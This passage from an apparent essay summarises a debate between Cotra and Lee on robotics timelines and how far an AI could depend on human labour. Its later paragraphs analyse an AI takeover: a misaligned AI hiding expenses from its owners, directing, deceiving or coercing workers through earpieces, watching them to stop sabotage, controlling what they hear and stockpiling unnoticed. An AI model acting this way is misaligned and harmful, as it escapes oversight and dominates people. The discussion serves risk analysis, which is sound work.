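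Lee's confidence comes from watching other robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of their upkeep and low profits. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take, and Waymo still needs years to expand. Lee thinks going from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to hundreds of millions of reliable ones would take another 10 to 20 years.

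Cotra and Lee disagree first about what limits today's robots. Cotra suspects that the main limit is the AI controlling them. If so, better AI could use the bodies that factories already make. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing, though dancing looks harder. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

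Lee is at least as worried about repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra asked whether people could extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels, if good robots existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but said nobody can predict in the same way when robots will become easy to repair.

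He also doubts that companies will want to remove the last human from most jobs. A simple stationary machine can often do 90% of a task at a lower cost than a humanoid robot, while a person carries parts to it and repairs it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

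Their last major dispute is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it will be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover what was missing by experiment. Lee questions whether it would be profitable, since replacing the staff might not make a factory much faster. Cotra replies that the bigger gain would come from being able to build more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than the industry can supply.

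Cotra also thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he compares it to building a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are far from building one that can land on a branch and use energy as efficiently as a bird does. He thinks a completely new technology like this could take decades to develop.

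Lee has the stronger case about hardware, because his examples show working robots spreading much more slowly than enthusiasts expected. But many of his reasons for expecting delay concern what companies find profitable. An AI that wanted independence might pay for robots that lost money, or hire Taiwanese engineers to teach it everything they knew. It would have to explain the expense to its owners or find the money elsewhere. So a misaligned AI could perhaps become self-sufficient sooner than it would through ordinary business, but with a greater risk of discovery.

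Cotra would make her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, and Lee would make his earlier if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair.

### An AI that directs human workers

AI might be able to replace people's expertise long before it can replace their physical labor. Cotra describes unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that, in theory, an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. But he doubts people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

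Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many workers the AI would need. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee's first guess is tens of millions of people, though he says he is unsure. He points out that the jobs are scattered across the world, with one person needed at a particular mine in Chile and another needed to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a floor to connect a cable.

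The number of workers needed matters because a small workforce could consist of volunteers. If one person in 100,000 were willing to work for an AI that had seized power, it would have about 80,000 helpers worldwide. That would be plenty if it needed 1,000 people. If it needed 20 million, or one person in 400, it would have to pay, deceive or force most of them. Cotra similarly argues that once a takeover requires only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of willing defectors or coerced workers becomes a serious concern.

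Earpieces would also weaken the workers' bargaining power. A chip engineer with rare knowledge can demand a great deal because the factory can't run without her. If the AI has that knowledge and needs only someone to do the manual work, it can replace her with almost anyone. In the selectorate example, making supporters easy to replace cut the payment needed to keep them loyal to about a tenth. Workers would also find it harder to hide sabotage, since the AI would know what they were supposed to do and could watch them do it.

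Lee's doubt that workers would submit is most convincing if the workers know whom they are working for. Many people already take instructions from software. Delivery drivers follow routes a program chose, and police officers arrest people because a database lists a warrant. A worker whose earpiece came with an ordinary employment contract might see nothing to rebel against. If the AI ruled openly, workers would have a reason to refuse, but each would still have to guess whether the others would refuse too, and the AI could control much of what they heard from one another.

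Distant suppliers would be harder for the AI to control. Suppose it needs 30 essential materials from different countries, and each has an independent 98% chance of remaining available for a year. The chance that all 30 remain available is about 55%. A government that the AI did not control could stop its own miners from supplying it, even if the miners were willing to. The AI could stockpile materials in advance to delay shortages, but this might attract attention.

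Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, work out how many people each one needs and track how that number changes. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.
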